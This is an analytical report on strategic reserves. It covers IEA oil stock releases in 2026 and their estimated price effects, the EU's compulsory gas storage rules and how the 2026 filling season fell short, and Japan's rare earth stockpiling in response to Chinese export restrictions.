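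Delivery was also slow. Mitrova and colleagues put deliveries by July at roughly 290 million barrels, which suggests that members released only about 40 million more between then and mid-October, while American diesel reached a record $6.52 a gallon. In mid-November, members still had 71 million barrels, including 15 million of diesel, to deliver by the end of February, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026).

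The remaining stocks are large but unevenly spread. In October, member governments still held about 1.1 billion barrels of public emergency stocks, including more than 200 million of diesel. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reported that the American reserve had fallen to about 284 million barrels and was on course to fall to 243 million. The US energy secretary has warned that draining it too far could damage the salt caverns that store the oil. Members have no deadline for refilling their stocks after a release, and refilling while prices are high would add to demand.

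### Whether members kept oil for themselves

A joint release achieves little if the same governments then stop their companies from exporting. In April the heads of the IEA, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund urged countries not to hoard fuel in this way (The Maritime Executive, *IMF Warns Against Fuel Hoarding*, 2026). Many governments ignored them. Heerman and Wessel (2026), in *Export restrictions don't solve scarcity; they redistribute it*, count 21 war-related restrictions on energy exports by late July.

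Most of the fuel export curbs came from countries outside the IEA. OPIS's *Countries Impose Fuel Export Restrictions During Global Energy Crisis* lists curbs by Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, China, India and Thailand, none of them members. South Korea, which is a member, capped its exports of refined products at the previous year's level while contributing 22.5 million barrels to the joint release. The cap was mild, since Korean refiners could still export as much as before, but it prevented buyers who had lost Gulf fuel from buying more from South Korea.

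The United States came closest to a serious breach. In the autumn, President Trump warned that he might ban diesel exports unless other members of the G7 group of rich democracies put more diesel on the market (Abnett and Hansen, *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release*, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson said a ban would "undermine our trust in the United States as a reliable partner" (Xinhua, *EU welcomes G7 no-ban decision, says export curbs would damage trust*, 2026).

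On 2 October the G7 (2026) announced a release of 100 million barrels over four months, with much of the diesel due in the first 20 days. Its members also reaffirmed that they would not restrict energy exports to one another. Trump then told reporters that "we were never going to do it", according to Fortune's *After threatening to ban U.S. exports of diesel fuel* (2026).

The threat seems to have sped up deliveries, though it probably added little oil. JPMorgan's analysts concluded that members had already promised most of the 100 million barrels in March. The threat also exposed a gap in the mutual guarantee. The IEA can ask a slow member to hurry but can't compel it to, so the largest exporter in the group used its own leverage, in the month before American elections. The G7's promise on exports doesn't fill the gap, because it covers trade among G7 countries and leaves out IEA members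 such as South Korea, Australia and Turkey.

### What a release does to the price

The effect of a release on the oil price is hard to isolate, because governments release oil when other large events are moving the market. On 17 January 1991, the day the first collective action began, crude fell by about a third. But American aircraft had started bombing Iraq hours earlier, and traders could see that Saudi oilfields were safe. The US government offered 33.75 million barrels from its reserve and found buyers for only about half.

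Economists therefore usually estimate how strongly oil supply and demand respond to price in general, and then apply the result to a release. The measure of response is an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1%. If both elasticities are small, a little extra oil has a large effect:

fall in price (%) ≈ extra oil as % of world supply ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

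*Oil Price Elasticities and Oil Price Fluctuations* (Caldara, Cavallo and Iacoviello, 2019) used sudden drops in production caused by events such as wars and strikes, which had little to do with demand, to estimate short-run price elasticities of about 0.10 for oil supply and 0.14 for demand. *Structural Interpretation of Vector Autoregressions with Incomplete Identification* (Baumeister and Hamilton, 2019) found larger elasticities, about 0.15 for supply and 0.35 for demand, using a model that tracks production, prices, stocks and economic activity together and combines the data with explicit prior assumptions.

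From mid-March to mid-October 2026, the IEA release averaged about 1.5 million barrels a day, or 1.5% of normal world consumption. The two sets of estimates give:

1.5 ÷ (0.10 + 0.14) ≈ 6%

1.5 ÷ (0.15 + 0.35) = 3%

At $100 a barrel, the release would have lowered the price by about $3 to $6. The effect was probably greater in the spring, when the oil was flowing faster. The US Treasury's estimate for 2022 is of a similar size. It calculated that year that American and allied releases had cut the US petrol price by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, when a gallon cost between $4 and $5 for most of the period. That range is plausible, although the Treasury was judging its own government's policy.

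These figures could be too high or too low, because they assume that all the released oil adds to supply. The effect is smaller if traders store some of the oil, and larger if the existence of the reserves prevents panic buying like that of 1979, in which case it also begins before any oil moves. Estimates from ordinary months may also be a poor guide to a year in which a fifth of the world's oil lost its usual route. Lowering the price of crude by a few dollars also did little for hauliers who needed diesel.

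### Members pay and everyone benefits

Released oil lowers the price for every buyer, whether or not the buyer's government paid for storage. IEA members use a little under half of the world's oil, so more than half of the saving goes to users elsewhere. If the 2026 release lowered the price by $5 a barrel, it saved the world's oil users about $500 million a day, including more than $250 million a day in countries that had contributed nothing.

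William Hogan's *Oil Stockpiling: Help Thy Neighbor* (1983) analyses the resulting problem. Each country counts only its own share of the benefit, so it stores less than would suit importers as a group. Small countries have the weakest incentive, since their stocks hardly affect the price and they benefit from everyone else's. The IEA's obligation is meant to correct this among its members, but it works imperfectly because the agency has no real penalty for missing the target. Australia fell below the required 90 days in 2012 and stayed below for years. Slovakia and Switzerland, both members, don't appear in the table of pledges for 2026.

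Countries outside the IEA are harder to bring in. The G7's summit in June 2026 encouraged all oil importers to build reserves in line with the 90-day standard, according to Maine Mirror's *G7 leaders call for resilient global growth*. During a release, the IEA asks large non-members not to add to their own stocks, but non-members can buy the released oil. In 2022 the US government sold almost a million barrels from its reserve to the trading arm of a Chinese state company, and Congress later banned such sales.

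But China was only partly a free-rider in 2026. It drew on its own vast reserve, which let it cut its crude imports in June to nearly their lowest level in ten years. That left more crude for other Asian refiners, much as an IEA release would have done. But its restrictions on fuel exports left less fuel for other countries and helped it build larger stocks of diesel and jet fuel than it had held in 2025.

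Helping outsiders also benefits members somewhat. Asian refineries need crude to make the diesel that Europe buys, and Mitrova and colleagues list reserve releases among the reasons Asian and Middle Eastern refineries recovered after the spring. The United States, which provided about 40% of the pledges, uses so much oil that its own savings from lower prices may justify a good part of the cost. Free-riding has therefore left the world's stocks smaller than they should be, but it has not stopped the largest members from holding them.

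### No member has a claim to a cargo

The 1974 sharing formula came closest to promising oil to a particular country. The embargoed member in the example above would have had a claim to 80 barrels a day, but it would have had to pay for them, and it had no claim to a named ship or a fixed price. A collective action promises less. Members put more oil on the market, and a country that is short must find a seller, outbid other buyers and get the oil to port.

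This is usually enough for a rich importer with open ports, because one barrel of crude can often replace another and tankers can change course. It helps less if the importer can't afford the crisis price or needs a fuel nobody has released. Distant stocks also take longer to arrive. In March, Asian members could release their own stocks immediately, but stocks in the Americas and Europe became available only from the end of the month (IEA, 2026). American crude then needed several more weeks at sea to reach Japan.

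A member's most dependable protection is therefore the oil on its own territory, which its government can direct to domestic refineries without asking anyone. Japan pledged 79.8 million barrels, equal to about 27 days of its imports, and much of it could go straight to Japanese users. The other members helped by lowering the price and, for the most part, keeping their exports open.

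## Compulsory gas storage in Europe

Fuel stored on a country's own territory is a dependable reserve only if a hostile supplier doesn't control the storage. In 2021 Europe had plenty of gas storage capacity on its own territory, but Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter, controlled about a tenth of it and left that share mostly empty in the months before Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Union responded in 2022 by requiring member states to fill their storage before each winter.

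### Low stocks before the invasion

Companies store gas underground, mostly in old gas fields and salt caverns. They buy it in summer and sell it in winter, when stored gas usually covers 25 to 30% of EU consumption. At the start of October 2021 storage was only 75% full, a ten-year low, according to the *Winter Supply Review 2021/22* (2022) by ENTSOG, the association of European gas network operators. By mid-December stocks had fallen to 690 terawatt-hours. In the previous five years they had not usually fallen that low until the third week of January, according to the think tank Bruegel.

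Gazprom's sites were about a quarter full when the heating season began. The average for all the others must therefore have been roughly:

(75 − 0.10 × 25) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 81%

Stocks elsewhere were somewhat low too, but Fatih Birol, head of the IEA, attributed half of the EU's storage deficit to Gazprom's sites, which made up a small share of capacity (CNN, 2022). Birol also said that Gazprom had reduced its short-term sales despite high prices, while other exporters had increased theirs. Moscow denied using gas as leverage, and Gazprom said it was delivering what its long-term contracts required.

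Gazprom's next actions are harder to explain commercially. From mid-March 2022 it withdrew gas from sites that were already badly depleted, and it didn't refill them although its pipelines had spare capacity. Argus Media's *Gazprom's European gas storage empties out* (2022) reports that several sites were essentially empty by the end of April, including Rehden in Germany, which can hold 44 TWh.

Russia then cut off one customer after another, starting with Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused to pay in roubles. It reduced flows through the Nord Stream pipeline to Germany in June and July and stopped them at the end of August. Altogether, Russia cut its pipeline deliveries to the EU by more than half (Aris, *Gas, panic in 2023*, 2023).

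Gazprom's storage sites show that a reserve on the buyer's territory gives little protection if the supplier decides whether to fill it. An American-run data centre in France has a similar weakness.

### Who had to fill, and how much

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1032* (2022) took effect on 1 July 2022. Its obligations depended on how much storage a country had:

| Member state | Obligation |
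|---|---|
| With storage | 80% full by 1 November 2022, and 90% by the same date in later years |
| With very large storage | No more than 35% of its average annual gas consumption |
| Without storage | Arrangements to store 15% of its annual consumption in other member states, or another agreed way of sharing the burden |
| Ireland, Cyprus and Malta | None while they have no pipeline to another member state |

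The 35% cap mattered to countries such as Austria, which can store about as much gas as it uses in a year. Without the cap, Austria would have had to pay for a reserve that mainly served its neighbours. The 15% rule made countries without storage contribute: a country that uses 40 TWh a year, for example, had to arrange for 6 TWh to be stored in other countries.

Governments could choose how to meet the target. They could oblige gas suppliers to store a minimum amount, pay companies to store gas, take unused space away from firms that had booked it, or appoint a body to buy any gas still needed. If a country fell well behind, the European Commission could recommend measures and, as a last resort, order them. The targets did not apply during any gas emergency that the Commission declared.

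To guard against hostile owners, the regulation also required national regulators to certify every storage operator, starting with operators of large sites that had been less than 30% full, on average, at the end of the previous two winters. If an owner could endanger supply, the regulator had to refuse certification or impose conditions, and it could force the owner to sell. Germany had already put Gazprom's German subsidiary under the control of the German network regulator in April 2022, and it nationalised the company that November.

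Unlike the IEA's oil rules, the regulation sets no conditions for releasing ordinary stored gas. The gas belongs to traders, who can sell it whenever the price suits them, so a site that is full on 1 November can be half empty by Christmas. Some governments also use a separate category, "strategic storage", which can be released only after the authorities are notified or give permission.

### Why a deadline makes gas dearer

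Storage normally pays for itself because gas costs more in winter than in summer. In 2026 it didn't. The IEA's analysts, writing in RiEnergia, found that Dutch gas, the European benchmark, averaged just over €50 per megawatt-hour (MWh) from March to August. From April to August, gas for delivery the following winter was on average €1.50 cheaper than gas for immediate delivery. Suppose a company bought at €50, sold in advance for the winter at €48.50, and paid €3 for storage, a figure chosen for illustration. Its result would be:

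€48.50 − €50 − €3 = −€4.50 per MWh

A company would lose €4.5 million on each TWh (a million MWh) it stored. Filling the EU's storage from 28%, its level in April 2026, to 90% takes about 700 TWh, so the total loss would be around €3.2 billion. No company will volunteer for that, so a government has to compel companies to store the gas or pay them to do it.

Compulsory storage then makes gas more expensive. If everyone knows that Europe must buy a certain amount by 1 November, a seller can hold out for a higher price in September. The extra buying raises summer prices but not winter ones, which increases the loss on storing gas, so still more compulsion or subsidy is needed. A buyer whose losses the state covers also has less reason to haggle. If a government promised to fill a reserve of AI chips by a fixed date, Nvidia could hold out for a higher price in the same way.

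Gas briefly cost more than €300 per MWh in August 2022, a record, and it is hard to say how much the deadline contributed. Analysts cited in S&P Global's *EU should loosen gas storage requirements after 2027* (2026) think it helped to drive prices up, but Russia was closing Nord Stream at the time and many French nuclear reactors were out of service. EU storage passed the 80% target around the end of August, two months early, so the European target can't have forced the purchases that followed, although Germany had set itself a stricter one of 95%. Fear of the coming winter probably raised prices as much as the law did.

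Germany's purchases show what this kind of buying can cost. Trading Hub Europe, the company that manages the German gas market, bought roughly 50 TWh in 2022 on the government's behalf, at an average of about €175 per MWh:

50 million × €175 ≈ €8.8 billion

By mid-January 2023 the price had fallen to around €60, so the same gas was worth €3 billion. The government recovered part of the loss through a levy, which gas users paid for three years. When the government abolished the levy at the end of 2025, the federal budget took over the remaining deficit of about €3.4 billion. Until the end of 2024 Germany also charged the levy on gas leaving the country, which angered neighbours such as Austria and the Czech Republic. They had no say in what Germany paid to fill its caverns, though Germany could fairly argue that they benefited from the stored gas.

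### What got Europe through the winter of 2022–23

EU storage was about 95% full on 1 November 2022, well above the target, and Europe had no serious shortage that winter. Other changes replaced much more of the lost gas than the storage rule did.

Russian pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by about 80 billion cubic metres (bcm) in 2022. Gas consumption fell by 55 bcm, or 13%, according to the IEA's *Europe's energy crisis* (2023), which attributed roughly a third of that fall to mild weather. Much of the rest came from factories that cut production or switched fuels. Imports of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which arrives by ship, rose by about 50 bcm, partly because China bought less during its pandemic lockdowns.

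Storage replaced none of the lost gas over the year as a whole. Stocks rose from 291 TWh at the end of March 2022 to about 620 TWh a year later. One bcm is about 11 TWh, so storage absorbed:

(620 − 291) ÷ 11 ≈ 30 bcm

Storage moved gas from summer to winter, as it does every year. Between November and March the level fell by about 39 percentage points, or 430 TWh, which was less than companies had withdrawn the winter before. If Europe had started at the legal minimum of 80% and used the same amount, it would have finished at 41%. Starting at 75%, as in 2021, would still have left 36%.

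Europe bought the extra gas as insurance when prices were highest, but the purchase was still defensible because nobody knew in August that the winter would be mild. A cold winter with no Russian gas could have used up most of the margin, and low stocks would probably also have kept prices higher.

Poorer importers bore some of the cost, because filling a reserve during a shortage raises the price for every buyer. Releasing oil from a reserve has the opposite effect. The IEA's *Gas Market Lessons from the 2022-2023 Energy Crisis* (2025) concludes that record prices made gas unaffordable for some consumers. Pakistan and Bangladesh could not afford enough LNG and suffered power cuts.

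### A duty to help neighbours

A 2017 EU regulation also requires member states to help each other in a gas emergency. A state that can no longer supply its households, hospitals and essential social services may ask connected neighbours for gas once it has exhausted its own emergency measures. The neighbours must then help, even if they have to cut off less essential users at home, such as factories. The country that receives the gas pays compensation.

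This is a stronger promise than the IEA makes with a collective release, because it gives a particular country a claim on particular neighbours. It is also politically harder to keep. A German minister might have to close a chemical plant in Bavaria to heat homes in Austria. The regulation left neighbouring governments to agree on prices and procedures in advance, and by the autumn of 2022 only a few pairs had done so. That December the EU adopted default terms for pairs that had not.

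No government invoked the solidarity mechanism during the crisis, but gas still crossed borders, mainly because traders sent it where prices were highest. France also started piping gas directly to Germany in October 2022 under a political agreement. The storage regulation helped by forbidding governments to block other countries from using storage on their territory. Ruven Fleming, an energy lawyer at the University of Groningen, told S&P Global that the solidarity arrangements are now much better defined than they were a few years ago. They have not yet been tested in a winter when one government has to close its own factories to supply another country's households.

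### Loosening the rule in 2025

By 2025 many governments thought the storage rule cost too much. The Sun reported their concern that the November deadline inflated prices by revealing how much gas Europe had to buy. *EU Nations Support More Leeway to Fill Gas Storage Before Winter* (Energy Connects) reported that the largest group in the European Parliament wanted a return to "market-based mechanisms". But a draft from the Council of the EU (2025), which represents the national governments, said the 90% target had been "fundamental" in the earlier crisis.

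The European Union kept the 90% target until the end of 2027 but let countries meet it at any time between 1 October and 1 December. They did not have to stay at that level afterwards. The intermediate targets became non-binding. In difficult market conditions a country could aim for 80%, and in some cases as little as 70%.

A wider window makes it harder for sellers to exploit a deadline, so widening it had little downside. The lower targets are a more awkward compromise, because gas is expensive to store when it is scarce, which is also when a reserve is most likely to be needed. A target that falls whenever filling becomes expensive will keep prices down, but it can't be relied on to produce a full reserve.

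### The filling season of 2026

The new flexibility faced its first serious test within a year. Storage was 28% full on 1 April 2026, a month after the war with Iran had almost closed the Strait of Hormuz to oil and LNG. The world lost almost a fifth of its LNG supply, according to the IEA's *Gas Market Report, Q2-2026* (2026). Qatar had provided only about 8% of the EU's LNG in 2025, but Asian customers who lost Gulf gas began bidding for cargoes that Europe wanted.

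Dan Jørgensen, the EU's energy commissioner, wrote to governments in March urging them to start filling gas storage early and aim for 80%. Starting early was meant to avoid a scramble that would push up summer prices, according to Bloomberg's *EU Tells Member States Not to Wait to Fill Up Gas Storage* (2026). Jørgensen wrote that the EU had "learned the pitfalls of uncoordinated action" (Euronews, 2026).

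Prices stayed far below 2022 levels, but storage sites didn't fill. From April to August, companies injected 10% less gas than the five-year average. Asian buyers were paying more for LNG, and hot weather and weak hydropower made European power stations burn more gas. Europe's LNG imports fell by 10% between March and June, and IEA slides (2026) list slower storage filling among the causes. Europe was partly outbid, but its companies also chose to buy less because storing gas wasn't profitable.

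| Date | EU storage |
|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | 83% |
| 1 April 2026 | 28% |
| 1 October 2026 | 72% |
| 1 November 2026 | 75% |
| 2 December 2026 | 64% |

ENTSOG's *Winter Supply Outlook 2026/2027* (2026) gives the October figures, and Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *EU-Kommission will weg von festen Füllzielen für Gasspeicher* gives those for November and December. The level at the start of November was the lowest since 2013, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Europe entering winter with lowest gas reserves since 2013*. Germany reached only 61.5%, below the combined target of about 70% for its sites.

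Kadri Simson, who was energy commissioner when the EU adopted the original rule, told S&P Global in early September that flexibility had helped to keep prices down. That was reasonable at the time. In late October, however, gas rose above €100 per MWh, three times its pre-war level, as Voloshin (2026), in *No easy heat*, reports. Gas that companies had declined to store at about €50 was suddenly worth twice as much. The gap between 75% and 90% is about 170 TWh. On the figures used earlier, filling it would have cost an expected loss of:

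170 million × €4.50 ≈ €0.8 billion

At the late-October price, the same gas would have been worth about €8.5 billion more than it cost. That figure overstates the missed gain, because buying another 170 TWh would have raised the summer price and probably lowered the autumn one. But it suggests that summer prices badly understated the danger, which is the best argument for requiring gas storage even when market prices make it look unprofitable.

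German officials played down the shortfall. Klaus Müller, head of the network regulator, said the storage targets were "no longer imperative for securing supply", though low levels could raise prices, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany widely misses winter gas storage target, fuelling calls for mandatory filling* (2026). Germany can now import LNG through its own terminals, which it could not do in 2021. The storage operators' association, whose members would profit from a filling obligation, said that emptier sites have lower pressure and release gas more slowly, so trouble is most likely in a cold spell from February onwards. ENTSOG also warned that storage could end the winter well below 30% if LNG stayed scarce.

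On 2 December the Commission proposed to let the 90% target lapse after 2027 and rely more on national risk assessments. Germany plans to drop its own targets by the end of March 2027 and to create a strategic gas reserve. Such a reserve would fix one weakness of the 2022 rule, which lets traders sell off stored gas in December, but the government would have to buy the gas in a tight market.

*EU rethinks mandatory gas storage as early cold exposes energy security gaps* (Oren, 2026) reports that a draft of the Commission's plan would require countries to prove they could supply households through seven days of extreme cold, 30 days of high demand, or a similar period without a major supplier. Recent disruptions have lasted longer than 30 days. Most of the Russian pipeline gas that Europe lost in 2022 never returned, and Gulf LNG exports were still reduced eight months after the strait closed.

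## Mineral stockpiles after the 2010 rare earth restriction

A supplier that restricts exports on purpose can wait until the buyer's stockpile runs out, whereas a cold winter ends whether or not Europe has filled its storage caverns. China can do this with rare earths, a family of 17 metals that manufacturers use in small amounts in magnets, glass, jet engines and many other products. By 2010 it produced 97% of the world's basic rare earth oxides, according to *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly* (Beattie, 2015). It restricted exports that year during a quarrel with Japan, and did so again in 2026 for much longer. Japan prepared in the years between, so its experience is a good test of what a mineral stockpile can do.

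The metals are not interchangeable. Light rare earths such as neodymium and cerium are fairly plentiful, while heavy ones such as dysprosium, terbium and yttrium are scarcer. Magnet makers add a little dysprosium or terbium to neodymium magnets so they keep their strength in hot motors. All rare earths pass through a similar supply chain. A mine produces ore, a separation plant splits it into individual oxides, and other factories turn the oxides into metals, alloys and magnets.

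### How long a stock lasts

A stock drains at the rate of use, less whatever supply still arrives:

months of cover = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly supply still arriving)

Suppose a country holds six months of normal use, and other suppliers can still provide 20% of what it needs. The stock lasts:

6 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 7.5 months

If manufacturers also cut their use by 30%, it lasts much longer:

6 ÷ (0.7 − 0.2) = 12 months

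A mineral stockpile is most valuable to a buyer that is also finding other suppliers and learning to use less. It keeps factories open during the first weeks of a restriction while the government negotiates. But filling it is awkward, because the only large seller is the country the buyer fears will restrict supply.

### The halt of September 2010

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan arrested the captain and extended his detention on 19 September. China suspended official exchanges and detained four Japanese nationals. From 21 September, Japanese companies reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped.

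Japan released the captain on 25 September, and Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments several days later. In *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, Wang, Cook and Teixeira describe further delays until mid-November, some of which affected cargoes bound for the United States and Europe.

China had already cut its export quotas in July. The French research institute Ifri put the total for 2010 at just over 30,000 tonnes, 40% less than the year before. Prices then rose sharply, with dysprosium oxide going from $91 a kilogram in January 2009 to $2,377 in August 2011, according to Sanderson (2026), a study for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. The peak came eleven months after Japan released the captain, so the quotas and fear of further restrictions probably explain more of the rise than the halt at the ports.

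### Whether China singled out Japan

China denied imposing an embargo, and some researchers accept its denial. Simon Evenett and Johannes Fritz examined Japanese customs records in *Revisiting the China–Japan Rare Earths Dispute of 2010* (2023) and found no general fall in imports of the kind an embargo should have caused. Ifri had suggested at the time that shipments to Japan would have fallen even without an embargo, because exporters were quickly using up their quotas.

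Wang and colleagues think customs data of this kind are too coarse to settle the matter. Broad trade categories mix cheap cerium with valuable dysprosium. If the tonnage halves while the price doubles, the value of trade doesn't change. A halt that starts late in one month and eases early in the next may barely show up in monthly totals.

Evidence from the companies also favors the view that shipments stopped. The Japanese government surveyed the industry in late September, and all 31 responding firms that traded rare earths reported obstacles. Traders had not expected exporters to exhaust their quotas before late October, and they said that even producers with plenty of quota left had been "dissuaded" from shipping. China's commerce minister said on television that companies might be holding back shipments out of patriotism, which suggests that some shipments had stopped.

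Officials most likely halted shipments to Japan informally for a short time, on top of a quota cut that affected everyone. The customs data suggest that the halt was too brief to do much damage by itself. A modest stock can cover a few weeks without deliveries, but it is much less help against a quota that lasts for years.

### What Japan did next

Japan already had a national stock of some rare metals, with a general target of 60 days' use. In 2020 it raised the target to as much as 180 days for the materials with the riskiest supply. The Japan Organization for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC), a state agency, manages the stock. Companies also built up their own stocks after 2010.

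JOGMEC's investments abroad were at least as important. In 2011 it and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian company with a mine in Australia and a separation plant in Malaysia. The plant was delayed for months in 2011 and 2012, according to Khaleej Times, as residents objected to its low-level radioactive waste. JOGMEC later backed a heavy rare earth project in Namibia, Lynas's expansion into heavy rare earths and a refinery in France. Under a deal announced in March 2026, Lynas will sell Japan 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium at no less than $110 a kilogram. The floor price protects Lynas if China raises its production quotas and prices collapse, as happened in 2023 and 2024.

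Manufacturers also learned to use smaller amounts of rare earths. Some makers of high-end glass replaced the cerium in their polishing powder with other materials, including zirconium (Seaman, 2012). The magnet maker Proterial is now expanding production of magnets without dysprosium or terbium. Japan has started recycling projects, but it is unclear how much they will yield.

Japan, the United States and the European Union complained to the World Trade Organization in March 2012. They won, but the final ruling came in August 2014, three years after the price peak. Such rulings can deter future quotas, but they take far too long to replace a stockpile.

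Japan's dependence on China fell less than this effort might suggest. Seaman calculated from customs data that 82% of Japan's rare earth imports came directly from China in 2010, while The New York Times' *China’s Threat to Block Rare Earths Has Put Japan on High Alert* gives 90% for that year and 60 to 70% for early 2026. *Lessons from Japan’s efforts to wean itself off Chinese rare earths* reports that the share had been rising again to around 70% because demand was growing faster than Japan's new supply. The totals also don't show Japan's main weakness, which was that nearly all of its dysprosium and terbium still came from China.

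### Why the first restriction faded

*Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, by Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes, treats the 2010 restriction as close to a best case for economic pressure, because one country controlled almost the entire supply of a useful input. It argues that buyers and sellers still adjusted in ways that kept the cost to Japan low. Beattie similarly argues that Chinese companies evaded the quotas with the same tricks they used to get around other countries' trade barriers.

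The price of cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to about $150 by the middle of 2011, according to the website HumanProgress. The increase gave glassmakers a strong reason to find a substitute. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that the 2010 restrictions also prompted innovation in foreign industries that use rare earths, perhaps enough to leave them better off.

But some of this adjustment depended on the state. Lynas got its $250 million from a public agency and a partner willing to share the risk, and its Malaysian plant might not have survived without them. Evasion also worked because China had many producers and weak control over them, and no buyer, including Japan, could count on that lasting.

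### The controls of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, during a trade war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and related products, including magnets. Exports of dysprosium oxide fell to zero in May. Some carmakers in Europe, Asia and the United States suspended production lines. Chinese officials then issued licences, and magnet exports for the whole year exceeded their 2024 level.

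In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to move certain goods between two other countries if Chinese rare earths made up more than 0.1% of the goods' value. China suspended these rules after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and in November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The April licensing rules stayed in force.

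Sanderson thinks the April controls probably influenced Trump's decision to reduce tariffs on China. If so, they gave China leverage within months that Gholz and Hughes would have expected the market to prevent. China may also have wanted to keep more heavy rare earths at home, because fighting in Myanmar had cut its imports of them a month before the controls.

China's restrictions on Japan were explicit. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that Japan would defend Taiwan if it were attacked. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to Japanese military users and for anything that might strengthen Japan's forces. In February it named 20 organisations it would not supply, including parts of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Japan's space agency. It put 20 more on a watch list, including Subaru and the components maker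 TDK.

The controls affected much more than the armed forces. Reuters reported in July that Chinese customs data showed no exports of dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan from November to May. Japanese figures show that the country's total dysprosium imports fell 82% from before the controls, to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, and yttrium imports fell 74% to 204 tonnes (Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026)).

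Alternative supply was far too small to close the gap. Reuters' *China squeezes Japan over rare earths in repeat of 2010 showdown* (2026) reports that Lynas produced 8 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium in the first quarter, while China had been sending Japan about 14 tonnes a month in 2024. Lynas has agreed to supply Japan with up to 75% of its heavy rare earths, which at that rate would be:

8 ÷ 3 × 0.75 = 2 tonnes a month

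That is about a seventh of what Japan had been getting from China, fifteen years after JOGMEC first invested.

Prices suggest that evasion is also much harder than in 2010. In October 2026 yttrium cost about $9 a kilogram inside China and at least $1,150 outside, according to Naumova (2026), who summarised a Financial Times report for the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Smuggling would be very profitable at those prices, so if the gap persists, Chinese officials must be controlling the border fairly well. China now has fewer producers, and it asks foreign buyers to declare how they will use the material.

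Gholz and Hughes may still be right in the long run. Sanderson counts almost $3 billion in US government commitments to rare earth companies over 2025 and 2026, and American firms have announced far more magnet capacity than the country would need to replace its direct imports. But David Merriman of the consultancy Project Blue told S&P Global that he expects bottlenecks in heavy rare earths outside China through 2026 and 2027. Importers therefore need enough stock to last until the new plants open.

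### Who was hit, and when stocks ran low

Magnet makers suffered first. By May, Shin-Etsu, one of the largest, had stopped taking new orders for magnets containing dysprosium, according to a customer quoted by Reuters. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What are the implications of China’s latest rare earth export restrictions* lists Toyota, Subaru and Suzuki among the carmakers Shin-Etsu supplies.

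Other companies reported much less trouble. TDK expected no major impact, and Mitsubishi Motors said in February that it had secured enough rare earths to last until mid-year. The watchmaker Citizen and the medical device maker Omron told Reuters that their earnings had not suffered significantly. Still, more than two-thirds of the nearly 200 stock exchange filings that mentioned rare earths in May and June contained warnings of actual or possible harm.

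Part of the explanation is that China kept selling Japan finished magnets in normal quantities. Carmakers could still buy Chinese magnets, but Japanese magnet makers could not buy the dysprosium they needed to compete. This limited the damage to Japan's economy but concentrated it on the magnet industry, which makes Japan less dependent on China.

Stocks explain much of the rest. By May the government was releasing some of its own stocks without disclosing the amounts. Secrecy is sensible because a supplier that knows the size of a stock knows how long it would have to withhold exports. But China can still estimate a good deal from the details buyers give in licence applications.

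By October, Japanese officials and trading executives were warning of yttrium shortages within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Chipmakers need yttrium for protective coatings in their equipment, so a shortage could spread to semiconductors. Even if Japan had started with the full 180 days of yttrium, at normal use and with imports at 26% of their old level the stock would have lasted only:

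6 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 8 months

Imports collapsed in December, so such a stock would have run out by about August. Companies must have held more of their own, used less, or both. Japan's preparations therefore kept most factories running for roughly a year, a considerable success, but China had still not lifted the restriction by then.

### The new stockpiles in late 2026

The largest new programme is Project Vault, a $12 billion American reserve announced in early 2026. The US government's Export-Import Bank is lending it $10 billion, according to E&E News' *G7 leaders roll out plan to cut reliance on China for minerals*. Baskaran (2026, *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*) reports that the commodity traders Glencore and Mercuria have committed another $1 billion to finding and storing minerals for US manufacturers.

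VaultCo, the company running the reserve, was preparing its first loans in October. According to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026), its executive chairman, Brett Lambert, said more than a dozen manufacturers would share up to $1 billion to buy the materials they had requested, with a similar number to follow. VaultCo would not name the manufacturers but might name the minerals.

Letting manufacturers choose the materials spares officials a difficult decision, because a carmaker knows which alloy it needs. It also makes the reserve closer to a shared warehouse than to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. A company that hasn't joined, or a foreign government, would presumably have no claim on it. Defence contractors have warned that the purchases could drive up the price of scarce materials (MiningMX, *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn*, 2026), as compulsory storage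 drove up gas prices in Europe.

International schemes are less advanced:

| Scheme | Who takes part | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| US–Japan framework, October 2025 | Two governments | Plans for joint stockpiling and rapid-response supply |
| EU plan, December 2025 | EU member states | A proposed centre for joint buying and storage, starting with a pilot |
| G7 declaration, June 2026 | G7 members, with Australia's support | Coordination of stockpiles and shared information |
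| Canadian partnerships, June 2026 | Canada with France, Germany, Italy and South Korea | A stated intention to stockpile together |

The EU's RESourceEU plan promised €3 billion for raw material projects, but EU law does not oblige any member state to hold mineral stocks. The G7 countries will take guidance from JOGMEC and the IEA's Critical Minerals Security Programme, and their production alliance is open to like-minded countries outside the group (G7). The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) announced the Canadian partnerships at a summit. These arrangements fall far short of the IEA's oil system, which has a 90-day stockholding obligation and joint releases.

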